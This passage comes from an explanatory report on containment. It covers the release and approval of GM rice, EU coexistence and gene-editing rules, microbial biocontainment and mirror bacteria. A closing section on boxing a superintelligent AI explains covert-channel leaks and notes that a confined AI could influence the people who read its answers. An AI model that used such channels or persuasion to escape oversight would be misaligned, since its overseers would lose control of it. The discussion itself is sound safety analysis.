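### Approval after the release

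Bayer asked the USDA to deregulate 601 on 18 August 2006, the same day the government announced the release. The department agreed on 24 November, which made it legal to grow and move the rice, although Bayer had no plans to sell it.

The decision used a shortened procedure for crops that closely resemble approved ones. APHIS, the USDA's plant health service, explained its reasoning in its *Response to comments*. Bayer had supplied molecular, biochemical and field data showing that 601 was similar to the two approved varieties and raised no new plant-pest issues. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for food safety, had evaluated the added protein in other crops several times. It had not carried out a full consultation on 601 itself, but it concluded that the rice posed no food safety concern. APHIS did not wait for investigators to establish how far the rice had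 spread, because it had already assumed in its analysis that farmers might grow 601 widely.

Of the 15,871 public comments, 354 supported the decision and most opposed it. Many of the opposing comments were form letters from campaigns. The Center for Food Safety, an American campaign group, called the policy "approval-by-contamination". Its legal director, Joseph Mendelson, warned in a press statement that The NewStandard quoted that the policy would make future releases of untested crops more likely. A developer that expects the government to legalise whatever escapes has less reason to pay for careful trials.

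The USDA had a good case on safety. It responded to the worry about incentives by saying that deregulation was not retroactive and that Bayer would remain responsible for any earlier violations. That response looked weaker a year later, when the investigation ended without a penalty. Meanwhile, the department had generalized its approach in a policy published in March 2007, under which it could decide that a low-level release needed no remedy if the crop was similar to one already deregulated and met the department's other criteria.

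Regulators refused to legalise StarLink in food but agreed to deregulate the rice, largely because the safety evidence differed. StarLink's Cry9C protein was new to the human diet and its allergy risk was unresolved, while the protein in the rice had already passed several reviews. Legalising a product after its release is easier to defend when its safety was reviewed earlier for other reasons, before anyone needed a favourable answer.

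### What the releases cost

American approval did not bind foreign buyers. Japan banned American long-grain rice. The European Union's 0.9% labelling threshold did not apply to varieties without European approval. The EU had taken up to a tenth of American long-grain exports, but its testing rules effectively ended that trade. Rice futures fell by nearly 14% but had recovered by the end of September 2006, so the price drop mainly hurt farmers who sold during those weeks. Greenpeace published an estimate that put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion, including lost exports, testing and recalls.

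Thousands of rice farmers sued Bayer. Every verdict in the early test cases found the company negligent, and in July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) explains that Bayer could withdraw if the farmers who joined accounted for less than 85% of the country's rice acreage between 2006 and 2009. The settlement gave developers a strong financial reason to keep trials contained, which the USDA's investigation had not given them.

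StarLink's costs are harder to isolate because large harvests in the United States and abroad also lowered maize prices. One group of economists estimated that American producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue in the 2000–2001 season. Aventis settled with maize farmers for $110 million.

These sums paid for lost sales and lower prices, and they don't measure the danger to health. By most estimates, the rice did more economic damage than StarLink, although it raised fewer doubts about safety. A trace of either crop was costly mainly because buyers refused it. They may have had good reasons to refuse, since they could not judge a variety their own regulators had never reviewed. But the size of the loss depended on trade rules and on how quickly someone could supply a reliable test.

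### Counting the releases

GAO lists six known releases of regulated GM crops into American food or feed, or into crops meant for them, between 2000 and 2008.

| Year | Crop | Cause given in the review | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink maize | Cross-pollination and mixing after harvest | Third-party test |
| 2002 | ProdiGene maize | Cross-pollination and plants left from an earlier trial | USDA inspection |
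| 2004 | Bt10 maize | Misidentified seed | Third-party test |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 601 | Not determined | Third-party test |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 604 | Not determined | Third-party test |
| 2008 | Event 32 maize | Under investigation | Developer's test |

Government inspectors caught only one of the six releases, and it was potentially among the more worrying. ProdiGene had engineered maize to make a protein for a pig vaccine, and a few plants came up the next year in a field of soybeans. The harvest went into a store holding 500,000 bushels, and the USDA had all of them destroyed before any could be sold. The review found no evidence that any of the releases had harmed human or animal health.

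The total number of releases is unknown. Between January 2003 and August 2007 the USDA recorded 712 violations or possible violations of its trial rules, 98 of which could have involved a release into the environment. Developers reported most incidents themselves. Inspectors visited only about a third of the trials run under the lighter of two sets of rules. They did not routinely test nearby plants for stray genes.

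Two campaign groups, GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, have tried to keep a worldwide count of GM contamination incidents. They launched their register in 2005 with 62 cases in 27 countries. *The GM Contamination Register* (2014), an analysis of the records, reports 396 incidents in 63 countries by the end of 2013. There seems to be no later published total. Inf'OGM (2014), a French information service on GM crops, still gave the 2013 figure when it updated its page in February 2026.

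The compilers oppose or criticise GM crops, but they require evidence such as an accredited DNA test, a government notice or a report from a reputable news agency. The register's counting method is a larger problem. It counts each GM variety once per country per year, so the spread of LibertyLink rice accounts for 28 incidents in 2006 alone. It also includes food that contains more approved GM material than its label allows, which is a much smaller failure than the escape of an experimental crop.

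Countries that test more find more contamination. Germany, the United States, France and Britain reported the most incidents, although three of the four grow little or no GM crops. About 60% of all entries came through the European Union's food alert system. The register therefore gives a minimum number of incidents and is a poor guide to which countries have the most contamination.

Rice accounts for a third of the incidents, although no country was growing GM rice commercially. Nearly all of the rice incidents involved LibertyLink rice or an experimental Chinese variety. The analysis includes nine cases in which the GM variety was not authorised for cultivation anywhere. Regulators generally did not require developers to supply a detection test before a field trial, so importers usually could not test for a specific experimental variety until someone had already found it.

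## Rules for growing GM and non-GM crops side by side in Europe

The European Union (EU) kept LibertyLink rice out because it had never authorised the variety. But it lets farmers grow authorised GM crops under national rules that limit mixing with non-GM crops. These rules are the main working model of coexistence, although European farmers have grown only one GM crop on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize called MON810.

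Before anyone may grow a GM crop in the EU, regulators assess its risks to health and the environment. They refuse authorisation if a risk can't be managed, and if it can, they make the necessary precautions a condition of authorisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the development of national co-existence measures* (2010) treat any remaining issues as economic. Coexistence rules therefore protect farmers' incomes and people's freedom to choose, while governments have separate emergency powers if an authorised crop turns out to be dangerous. In the case of StarLink maize, by contrast, separation was supposed to protect health.

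### The 0.9% threshold

A seller must label food or feed as GM if more than 0.9% of any ingredient comes from GM crops. At or below that level, the seller can leave off the label only if the GM material got in by accident or was technically unavoidable. A miller who deliberately blended in 0.5% GM material would still have to label the flour.

Demont and Devos, in *Regulating coexistence of GM and non-GM crops without jeopardizing economic incentives*, describe the figure as a political balance between seed and food companies, which wanted a higher threshold, and consumers and campaign groups, who wanted a lower one. Measurement also becomes less accurate at lower levels. The figure is not a safety limit, and other countries chose different thresholds. Sellers in the United States could call food GM-free with up to 5% GM content. Canada's organic standard allowed none, and organic farmers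 there said that stray GM canola made it impossible to certify their own canola.

In 2007 EU agriculture ministers decided that organic food could also contain up to 0.9% GM material by accident and keep its organic label. But buyers can set a stricter limit.

Suppose that a farmer grows conventional maize near a GM field. The figures are invented. The farmer's seed already contains 0.3% GM material, pollen from the neighbouring field adds 0.4%, and grain left in a shared harvester adds 0.1%:

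0.3% + 0.4% + 0.1% = 0.8%

The harvest passes the legal threshold and needs no label, but a food company that accepts only 0.1% will refuse it. Moving the GM field further away would not change this, because even without stray pollen the total would be 0.4%, and the seed alone contributes three times the buyer's limit. If stray pollen adds 0.55% instead of 0.4% the following year, the total reaches 0.95%, which is above the legal threshold, and the farmer has to sell the crop as GM.

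A limit of 0.1% GM material is close to the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure, so a buyer who sets it is in effect asking for none. Growers in a region with GM crops would struggle to meet this limit even with major changes to their methods.

### Distances, machinery and registers

Demont and Devos compare preventive coexistence rules to speed limits, and liability rules to the consequences of speeding. In the EU, farmers who grow GM crops must take the preventive measures because they are the newcomers.

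The best-known preventive rule is the isolation distance, a minimum gap between a GM field and a non-GM field of the same species. The amount of pollen falls quickly with distance. Demont and Devos report that 10 to 50 metres is generally enough to keep pollen from raising the GM content of neighbouring maize above 0.9%. The distance needed depends on the purity of the seed, the layout of the fields, the weather and whether the two crops flower at the same time.

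National rules often go well beyond this range. Dobbs, in *Excluding Coexistence of GMOs?*, a legal analysis from 2011, gives the following distances for maize:

| Country | From conventional maize | From organic maize |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 50 m | 75 m |
| Netherlands | 25 m | 250 m |
| Germany | 150 m | 300 m |

Germany requires six times as much distance between GM and non-GM maize as the Netherlands does, a gap that differences in how far pollen travels do not explain. Dobbs infers that governments were often trying to limit mixing more than the law required, especially near organic crops.

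The land affected grows faster than the distance does. For a square field of one hectare, 100 metres on each side, the area within *d* metres of the edge is

400*d* + π*d*² square metres

which is about 1.2 hectares at 25 metres and about 40 hectares at 300 metres. Where farms are small, a single hectare of organic maize could stop several neighbours from growing GM maize. If those neighbours plant non-GM maize instead, their fields need protection as well, and more farmers have to give up the GM crop. Demont and Devos call this a domino effect, and they illustrate it with an imaginary landscape in which only small clusters of GM fields survive.

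They prefer pollen barriers, which are strips of non-GM maize along the edge of either field. The strip catches incoming pollen and sheds competing pollen, so it works much better than bare ground of the same width. The farmer sells the strip's harvest as GM. Neighbours can negotiate who plants the strip and who compensates whom, and they can skip the strip if nobody nearby is selling GM-free maize.

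Both measures deal only with pollen. Seeds dropped at one harvest can also sprout in the next crop. Grain can mix in drills, harvesters, trailers and stores, so farmers have to clean their equipment between crops or use separate sets. Governments also keep registers of where GM crops are growing. Without a register, an organic farmer may not know which neighbour to negotiate with or which part of the harvest to test.

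### Who pays when crops mix

The EU leaves compensation to its member states, whose approaches have differed widely. Ireland relied on its ordinary courts and existing environmental liability law. Portugal made growers liable if they were at fault and set up a compensation fund. France made GM growers liable for financial losses from mixing even if they were not at fault. Under French law, a grower who breached the required distance also risked up to two years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The law also protected GM growers, with a higher maximum penalty of three years and €150,000 for anyone who damaged a GM crop.

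A compensation rule tied to the labelling threshold would give the farmer in the example nothing, because the harvest did not legally need a GM label. The loss came from a private buyer's stricter standard.

The European Commission's 2003 guidance tied coexistence measures to the 0.9% labelling threshold. Its 2010 recommendation, which is not binding, accepted that organic and some conventional growers can lose money at lower levels of GM content. The labelling threshold did not change, but states could aim below 0.9% to protect these growers. They could also keep GM crops out of large areas if they showed that nothing else would keep other crops pure enough. Any such measure had to be proportionate to the need.

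Fifteen member states had already passed their own coexistence legislation by 2009, according to EUbusiness. Dobbs argued that the 2010 recommendation gave states firmer grounds for strict rules and that, together with the domino effect, it might eventually drive GM crops out altogether. In 2015 the EU let governments exclude GM crops more directly, by banning the cultivation of authorised ones. Wageningen University & Research's *Special Issue on GMO Coexistence* lists Austria and Germany among the countries with bans, although both import large amounts of GM crops, for example as animal feed.

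### Practice in Spain and Portugal

Spain has the most experience of growing GM maize beside non-GM maize. In 2007 its farmers planted 75,000 hectares of GM maize, about a fifth of the country's grain maize. Demont and Devos wrote in 2008 that they knew of no economically important coexistence problem there or elsewhere in the EU.

The EU-funded research project PRICE later tested coexistence measures in the field. *Asynchronous flowering or buffer zones* describes one experiment on small farms in a region where about 75% of the maize was GM, which the researchers considered a worst case. They tried both buffer zones and staggering the crops so that GM and non-GM maize flowered at different times. Both methods kept mixing within EU rules without unnecessary cost. The researchers cautioned that the results would not transfer easily beyond temperate areas such as southern Europe. A shorter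 summer, for instance, would leave less room to delay sowing.

The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, concludes that existing measures were practical on farms and along the supply chain. They cost extra, and consumers paid part of that.

Testbiotech's *EU project PRICE biased in favour of industry* (2015) objects that the project's press release left out results from Portugal, where investigators had found GM maize in bakery products, in some cases at quite high levels. These results weaken the broader conclusion about the supply chain, but they don't contradict the Spanish field trials. Grain can mix at merchants, mills and bakeries after it leaves the farm, and isolation distances between fields can't prevent that.

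The lack of reported trouble in Spain is also weaker evidence than it looks. A report from the JRC, the Commission's research service, found that member states had little experience monitoring whether their maize measures worked, because few of them grew GM maize commercially. There might be few complaints because the measures succeeded, because buyers paid no premium for GM-free maize, or because organic growers had stopped planting maize near GM fields.

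The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that farmers in southern Europe can, with some care, keep the GM content of non-GM maize below 0.9%. Maize is also one of the easier crops to keep separate, because it has no wild relatives in most of Europe and its fallen seeds rarely survive a cold winter. Oilseed rape does have wild relatives there, and its seeds can survive in the soil for years.

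### Coexistence or contradiction

Levidow and Boschert doubt that any set of rules can be neutral between farming systems. A longer isolation distance protects organic growers better but makes it harder for other farmers to grow GM crops. Each proposed rule made some choices easier than others, even though the Commission said it wanted farmers to choose freely.

Levidow and Boschert argue more broadly that the two kinds of farming sell different things. Large-scale commodity farmers compete on efficiency and can treat GM seed as one more input. Other farmers sell quality, local origin and a connection with nature, and their food's value depends partly on its reputation. A network of European regional authorities promoted GM-free zones as a brand for such food. A GM field could damage that brand even if tests found no GM material in any neighbouring harvest. Levidow and Boschert conclude that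 GM crops and the alternatives are in contradiction in regions that farm this way.

Demont and Devos argue that if shoppers pay a real premium for GM-free food, farmers have a reason to keep GM and non-GM crops apart and can afford to do it. Without that premium, a strict rule reduces GM growers' income and protects almost nobody. They worry that opponents of GM crops could use rules requiring long distances between fields to create GM-free zones where demand for GM-free food is weak.

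Both arguments can be right about different products. Many buyers of animal feed do not care whether it is GM, so long distances between GM and non-GM fields are hard to justify for feed crops. But farmers in a region that depends on a GM-free reputation could lose that reputation as well as the purity of their grain, and a threshold for GM content cannot protect the reputation.

The two sides also disagree about who should pay for separation. In most trades, producers who want a higher price for a special quality pay to preserve it, as growers of certified seed do. Organic growers object that they did not introduce the GM material they are trying to keep out. The EU has partly accepted this by placing the duties of separation on GM farmers, and some governments require wider gaps around organic crops. But wider gaps do not prevent contamination from impure seed or shared machinery, so organic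 growers whose buyers want almost no GM material may still have to pay for cleaner seed, testing and separate storage. An organic farmer who loses certification can be shut out of the organic market for several years. IFOAM EU and FiBL's *Socio-economic impacts of GMOs on European agriculture* (2017), a study by organic farming organisations, also includes the extra costs that seed companies bear before planting to keep GM material out of their breeding programmes.

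### Plants that spread less pollen

Containment can make coexistence cheaper. Transcontainer, an EU-funded project with 15 partners, worked on biocontainment, which here means changing a GM plant to stop its added genes from spreading. Boutilier explains in *Project Transcontainer* that public concern about genes moving into other crops and wild relatives prompted interest in the technology.

The project's description on CORDIS sets out three approaches. The first puts the added gene into plastids, the parts of a plant cell that include chloroplasts. Most crops inherit plastids from the mother plant, so pollen rarely carries the gene. The second prevents flowering, which suits crops grown for their leaves or roots, such as ryegrass and sugar beet. The third controls whether pollen and seed pass the gene on. Seed companies need fertile plants to produce seed, so the researchers also planned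 switches that could restore fertility.

None of these methods is a perfect barrier. Pollen occasionally carries plastids, for example. Coexistence only requires the leak to be small, though any leak would be a serious flaw in the containment of a dangerous organism. If the GM maize in the earlier example spread a tenth as much of the added gene through its pollen, the contribution from pollen would fall from 0.4% to 0.04%, and the total from 0.8% to 0.44%. The government could then shorten the isolation distance and still expect the harvest to pass. The buyer with the 0.1% limit would still refuse it, because changing the pollen doesn't reduce contamination from impure seed or a dirty harvester.

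### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

Thresholds, tests and compensation claims all depend on being able to tell GM crops from non-GM ones. Older GM crops usually carry a gene from another species, which laboratories can test for. New genomic techniques (NGTs), such as gene editing, let breeders make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA. The same change might also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding. A network of European GM-testing laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish plants with identical DNA by how they were made.

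In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from newer mutation techniques were subject to the full legislation on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, replaces that approach with two categories. According to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the new law has been in force since 16 July 2026, but its rules start to apply only two years later, on 17 July 2028.

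Category 1 covers plants whose changes could have occurred in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number. A developer must ask the authorities to verify that a plant qualifies, which is a technical check with no risk assessment. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. Once a plant has category 1 status, GMO rules no longer apply to it, so it needs no GMO authorisation, food made from it carries no GM label, and the 0.9% threshold does not apply.

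All other NGT plants are in category 2 and remain under GMO law, which requires risk assessment, labelling and traceability. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) confirms that governments may still restrict or ban their cultivation.

Seed bags for category 1 plants must carry the words "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list every approved plant. Organic farmers may not use either category. But an organic crop still complies with organic rules if the presence of category 1 material is accidental or technically unavoidable, and the regulation sets no maximum amount. The legislators reasoned that organic producers already keep their crops apart from conventional ones and should not need extra precautions. Governments may adopt measures to protect organic farming where necessary, for instance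 on islands.

Campaigners consider this far too little. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe describes category 1 plants as "invisible and undetectable", with no labelling or traceability requirements at all. He is wrong about seed, which must have a label, but largely right about the harvest. In September 2026 a coalition of breeders, farmers and food businesses asked the Court of Justice to overturn the regulation. According to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, they object that there is no field register or buffer-zone rule for category 1 crops, and that GMO-free producers will bear the costs of separation. One of their lawyers, Gerd Winter, acknowledges that it will be difficult to get the court to hear the case.

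The separate streams will continue, but they will have to rely on paperwork for much of what tests establish now. With older GM crops, a mill can test a delivery and compare the result with a threshold. A mill that wants to avoid category 1 maize will need contracts and records that trace the grain back to the label on the seed bag. A laboratory might find a known edit in the grain, but it often could not prove that anyone had edited the plant. StarLink showed how fragile such a system can be when only the farmer knows for certain what was planted, and the records will not include pollen that drifts in from neighbouring fields.

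Supporters of the regulation can reply that nothing harmful is being mixed. If a category 1 plant is equivalent to a conventional one, keeping it separate protects a preference about how crops are bred, and organic certification already depends heavily on checking production methods. That reply is reasonable on safety if the criteria for equivalence are sound, but it doesn't help a shopper who pays more for organic food partly to avoid gene editing.

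The exemption benefits organic growers because they cannot lose their certification over accidental mixing with a category 1 crop. But it leaves no measurable limit on that mixing, and growers could lose their price premium if shoppers stop trusting the organic label, even if no one has broken a rule. Growers may also face patent claims, since companies can patent category 1 plants and patented material may drift into a neighbour's field. The legislators said that such accidents differ from ordinary infringement, and they called for a voluntary code under which patent owners would settle these disputes amicably.

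The Commission must eventually evaluate the regulation's effects on the organic sector, including how consumers see it. The timetable makes that evaluation unlikely before 2033. Legislators could tighten the rules then, but if seed stocks have already mixed, there may be no test that can distinguish the seeds so they can be separated.

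## Engineered microbes and mirror bacteria

Reducing a crop's pollen only has to keep mixing with other crops low. Engineered microbes often need stricter biocontainment, because a single bacterium can start a population. Biologists build safeguards into the organism itself, so that a cell that escapes the laboratory should die or stop growing.

### Safeguards inside the cell

The simplest safeguard is to make the microbe depend on a nutrient that laboratory staff supply. Engineers do this by removing a gene the microbe needs to make the nutrient itself. Lee and Chan point out in their 2018 review, *Next-generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms*, that the microbe may find the same nutrient outdoors, because other organisms make it. A stricter version makes the microbe depend on a substance that does not occur in nature. Another safeguard is the kill switch, a set of added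 genes that poisons the cell when a chemical signal disappears.

Mutation can defeat either kind of safeguard. The bacteria in a flask copy their DNA billions of times, and a copying error that breaks the poison gene leaves a cell that no longer needs the signal. Natural selection may then favour the mutant, since safeguards often slow a cell's growth even in the laboratory. In one kill-switch study, researchers removed parts of the cell's machinery that cause mutations, and the escape rate fell by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

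Bacteria also pass genes to one another. An escaped cell might pick up the gene that engineers removed, which would end its dependence. Or it might die but leave its engineered genes in a wild bacterium. These often include genes for antibiotic resistance, which could do harm in a new host. Making a cell dependent on a synthetic nutrient does not prevent its engineered genes from spreading this way.

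### One escapee in a hundred million

Researchers usually judge these safeguards against a figure from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), fewer than one escapee per hundred million cells. In the 2024 edition of its guidelines for genetic research, NIH uses this figure to certify certain combinations of a laboratory microbe and the DNA it carries. NIH certifies a combination for "a high level of biological containment" if fewer than one cell in a hundred million survives, or passes on the added DNA, under laboratory conditions that imitate the natural environment. Lee and Chan describe the figure as the rate that NIH considers acceptably safe, but the test does not establish how many cells can safely escape.

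NIH has separate rules for cultures of more than 10 litres. Except with the least hazardous strains, staff must grow the microbes in closed equipment and filter the exhaust gases, and they must normally kill the cells by a proven method before removing the fluid. NIH has no standard large-scale rules for organisms that need a level 4 laboratory, and would set them case by case.

Scale matters because the rate is per cell. Consider a 1,000-litre tank with a billion cells in each millilitre. The tank holds

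10^6 ml × 10^9 cells per ml = 10^15 cells

and at one escapee per 10^8 cells, the expected number of escapees is

10^15 × 10^−8 = 10^7

or ten million. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* (2024) notes that a single millilitre of dense culture can hold 10^8 cells, and calls the threshold "clearly insufficient" for industrial use. The best rate in Lee and Chan's review, for dependence on a synthetic nutrient, is one in 10^12. At that rate the tank would still hold about a thousand escapees.

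If two safeguards each failed in one cell in 10^8 and the failures were independent, both would fail in one cell in 10^16, giving an expected 0.1 escapees in a tank of 10^15 cells. But the failures are not independent, because a cell that mutates unusually fast is more likely to lose both safeguards.

The figure of ten million omits most of what determines the harm. An escapee here is a cell that can grow without the conditions its safeguard requires. All ten million may still be in the tank, where heat can kill them. Above all, the calculation does not show whether a cell that gets out will survive. Wild bacteria compete with it for food, predators and viruses attack it, and its engineered traits are often a burden outdoors. The National Research Council expected that most engineered organisms would pose no risk if they escaped, and Lee and Chan knew of no biological hazard that one had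 caused.

The measured escape rate also depends on the test. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* (2025) reports a safeguard that fewer than one in 10^10 bacteria escaped in the laboratory. After the bacteria had passed through a mouse, the rate was about one in 10^7, at least a thousand times higher. According to *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (2024), laboratories have no standard conditions for measuring escape, do not consistently test for gene transfer, and have done few trials in real environments.

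These gaps are tolerable for most engineered microbes because an escaped cell probably won't survive long. Mirror bacteria worry biologists because the usual causes of death might not affect them.

### The warning of December 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and the reversal would have to happen all at once.

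Some researchers hoped to make such organisms, partly out of curiosity and partly because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them useful as drugs. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American lawmakers, describes two 2019 grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells at the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. A 1992 letter to the journal Science, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* at a workshop (2025), had already said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that its makers should consider this before they started.

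In December 2024, 38 scientists published a much fuller warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in the same journal (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Creating such bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them.

One concern about mirror bacteria is that they might evade the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that help trigger an immune response, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply, in an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

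Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use some common nutrients, but others have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow in many environments. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Much of this is inferred from isolated molecules and ordinary bacteria, because no mirror cell exists to test.

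### Why the group did not ask for better barriers

Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such work and rules to prohibit producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes or on most research into synthetic cells.

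They had considered containment but did not think it would be reliable enough. High-containment laboratories have accidents, as happened at Pirbright and in Beijing. Mutation or human error could defeat a dependence on synthetic nutrients, and adding more dependences would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Even a one-litre flask holds 10^12 cells at a billion cells per millilitre, so at the best rate in Lee and Chan's review, the expected number of escapees is one. A single escapee hardly matters if it is a mutant of an ordinary laboratory strain, but it might if it is a mirror bacterium that could live outdoors.

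A mirror bacterium might be easier to contain than an ordinary one in one respect. Natural enzymes cannot read mirror DNA, so the bacterium presumably could not regain a missing gene from wild bacteria, though it could still mutate.

Adamala and colleagues also distinguish between making an organism safe and making it secure. Even if a mirror bacterium could never grow outside the laboratory, other people could remove its safeguards or repeat the work without them, and better barriers at the first laboratory would not prevent this. The group thinks removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy once the organism existed.

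A release might also be irreversible, which is the main reason to avoid building mirror bacteria rather than rely on better containment. Officials ended the Pirbright outbreak by slaughtering livestock, and quarantine helped to stop SARS. Both failures did serious harm, but they ended, and people could learn from them. Mirror bacteria that became established in the wild could keep infecting people, animals and crops. The group expects mirror antibiotics and resistant crops to protect only a fraction of what would be at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

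With a hazard like this, a small annual risk is acceptable only for a short time, because the risk adds up over years and sites, as in the fifty-site example. Better barriers would slow this, but each research programme would still add to the total risk every year.

Not building mirror bacteria would also mean giving up unusually little. No industry depends on them, and chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. Unlike smallpox virus, mirror bacteria are not held in any laboratory, so there are no stocks to surrender or lose track of. It is harder to argue against building a technology with larger expected benefits, such as superintelligent AI, which some people also think nobody should build.

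### Support, doubts and where to draw the line

In February 2025, scientists met to discuss mirror life at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on containment principles for recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That year, two members of the Science group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They also announced further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

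*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who told Nature in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed with that judgement. Glass was one of the 38 people who wrote the warning. Experts agree much less about how strong the evidence is and which research to restrict.

Participants voiced those disagreements at a workshop in Washington in September 2025, held at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that promotes discussion of the risks. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their views without endorsing them. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating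 mirror organism.

Adams and Lynn Rothschild also warned of survivorship bias. Biologists study organisms that have survived, but the fossil record contains many that failed, so successful species may give too favourable a picture of a new organism's chances. The immune argument is also uncertain, because nobody has tested whether the body can learn to make antibodies against proteins on the surface of a mirror cell.

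These are good reasons to doubt the worst case, but they do not justify building a mirror bacterium to test it. Researchers can instead study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot multiply, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. Waiting for those results will do little harm if they are reassuring, whereas building the organism first may do irreversible harm if the warning is right.

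Some participants still thought built-in safeguards might help, and asked whether making artificial cells depend on many nutrients at once could make them harmless. Alta Charo, a legal scholar, noted that built-in controls let scientists be bolder with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. She compared the controls to nets around a trampoline, which let people jump higher. The Science group objects that other people could build the organism without such controls.

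Charo was also wary of moratoria with no defined end. The organisers of a 2015 summit on human genome editing advised waiting for a "societal consensus" without defining it, which she said amounted to a call for prohibition. The Science group's demand for "compelling evidence" has a similar weakness, because the article does not specify what would be enough. Laboratory work could show that immune systems cope better than expected, but no one could safely test whether mirror bacteria would spread through the world's ecosystems.

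A badly drafted ban could also stop useful research. Charo recalled that some early bans on human cloning covered pure laboratory work as well as attempts to produce a child. Microbiologist Michael Imperiale said the gain-of-function debate had lost the distinction between experiments that raise security concerns and ordinary biology. He wanted people to distinguish research on mirror molecules from the creation of mirror life.

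The hardest limit to set may be on the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Andrew Ellington suggested that creating one might be a red line, because it might lead towards self-replication. Banning mirror ribosomes would stop the work earlier than banning complete mirror genomes, but it could also restrict a promising way to make mirror proteins for medicine. Joel Schneider thought that large technical hurdles might still remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror organism.

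Scientists have been able to hold back without much sacrifice partly because nobody can yet make mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by the research institute RAND in November, estimates that it could become possible in ten to thirty years. Matthew Nicotra, one of the guide's five authors, also co-wrote the *Science* warning, so the guide is not a fully independent check on it. Permitted work on mirror molecules and synthetic cells will gradually make mirror life easier to create, so Adamala and colleagues want governments to review the limits regularly. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further in a draft report and called for an international moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo pointed out that no mechanism exists to enforce it.

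## Proposals to box a superintelligent AI and the arguments against them

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not trust any barrier to contain the bacteria. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, have argued about barriers for decades. AI boxing, or confining such a system to a narrow, supervised channel, grew out of an older computer security problem unrelated to intelligence.

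### Confining an ordinary program

In the early 1970s, many people often shared one computer, and a customer might run a program that belonged to somebody else. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop such a program from passing confidential data back to its owner. Suppose a firm runs an outside accountant's program on its payroll. The program has to read the salaries, so the firm can't protect them by locking the file. The firm can also see from wrong figures that the program has miscalculated, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

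Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that its owner reads later. It can send information through a legitimate channel, such as the bill the owner receives for the work. Restricting the form of the bill can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. A program can also use a covert channel, a side effect that nobody designed to carry information, such as its effect on the computer's load. Forbidding the confined program from calling any other program would certainly prevent leaks, but Lampson called this "quite impractical" because the ban would have to cover even innocuous requests to the operating system, which can also leak.

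The alternative was to trust the operating system to block every channel. Lampson argued that this was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking them could also be expensive. For a customer who could accept some leakage, it was cheaper to limit how much information the covert channels could carry. Like the permitted leak rate of a reactor building, such a limit suits only some hazards, since a few dozen bits may be enough to give away a short password even though they reveal very little of a large payroll.

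Boxing a superintelligence differs from Lampson's problem because the AI's answers are themselves a threat, since they may influence the person who reads them. The payroll firm can safely read its program's answers, because the threat in that case is that the program will leak data to its owner.

### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

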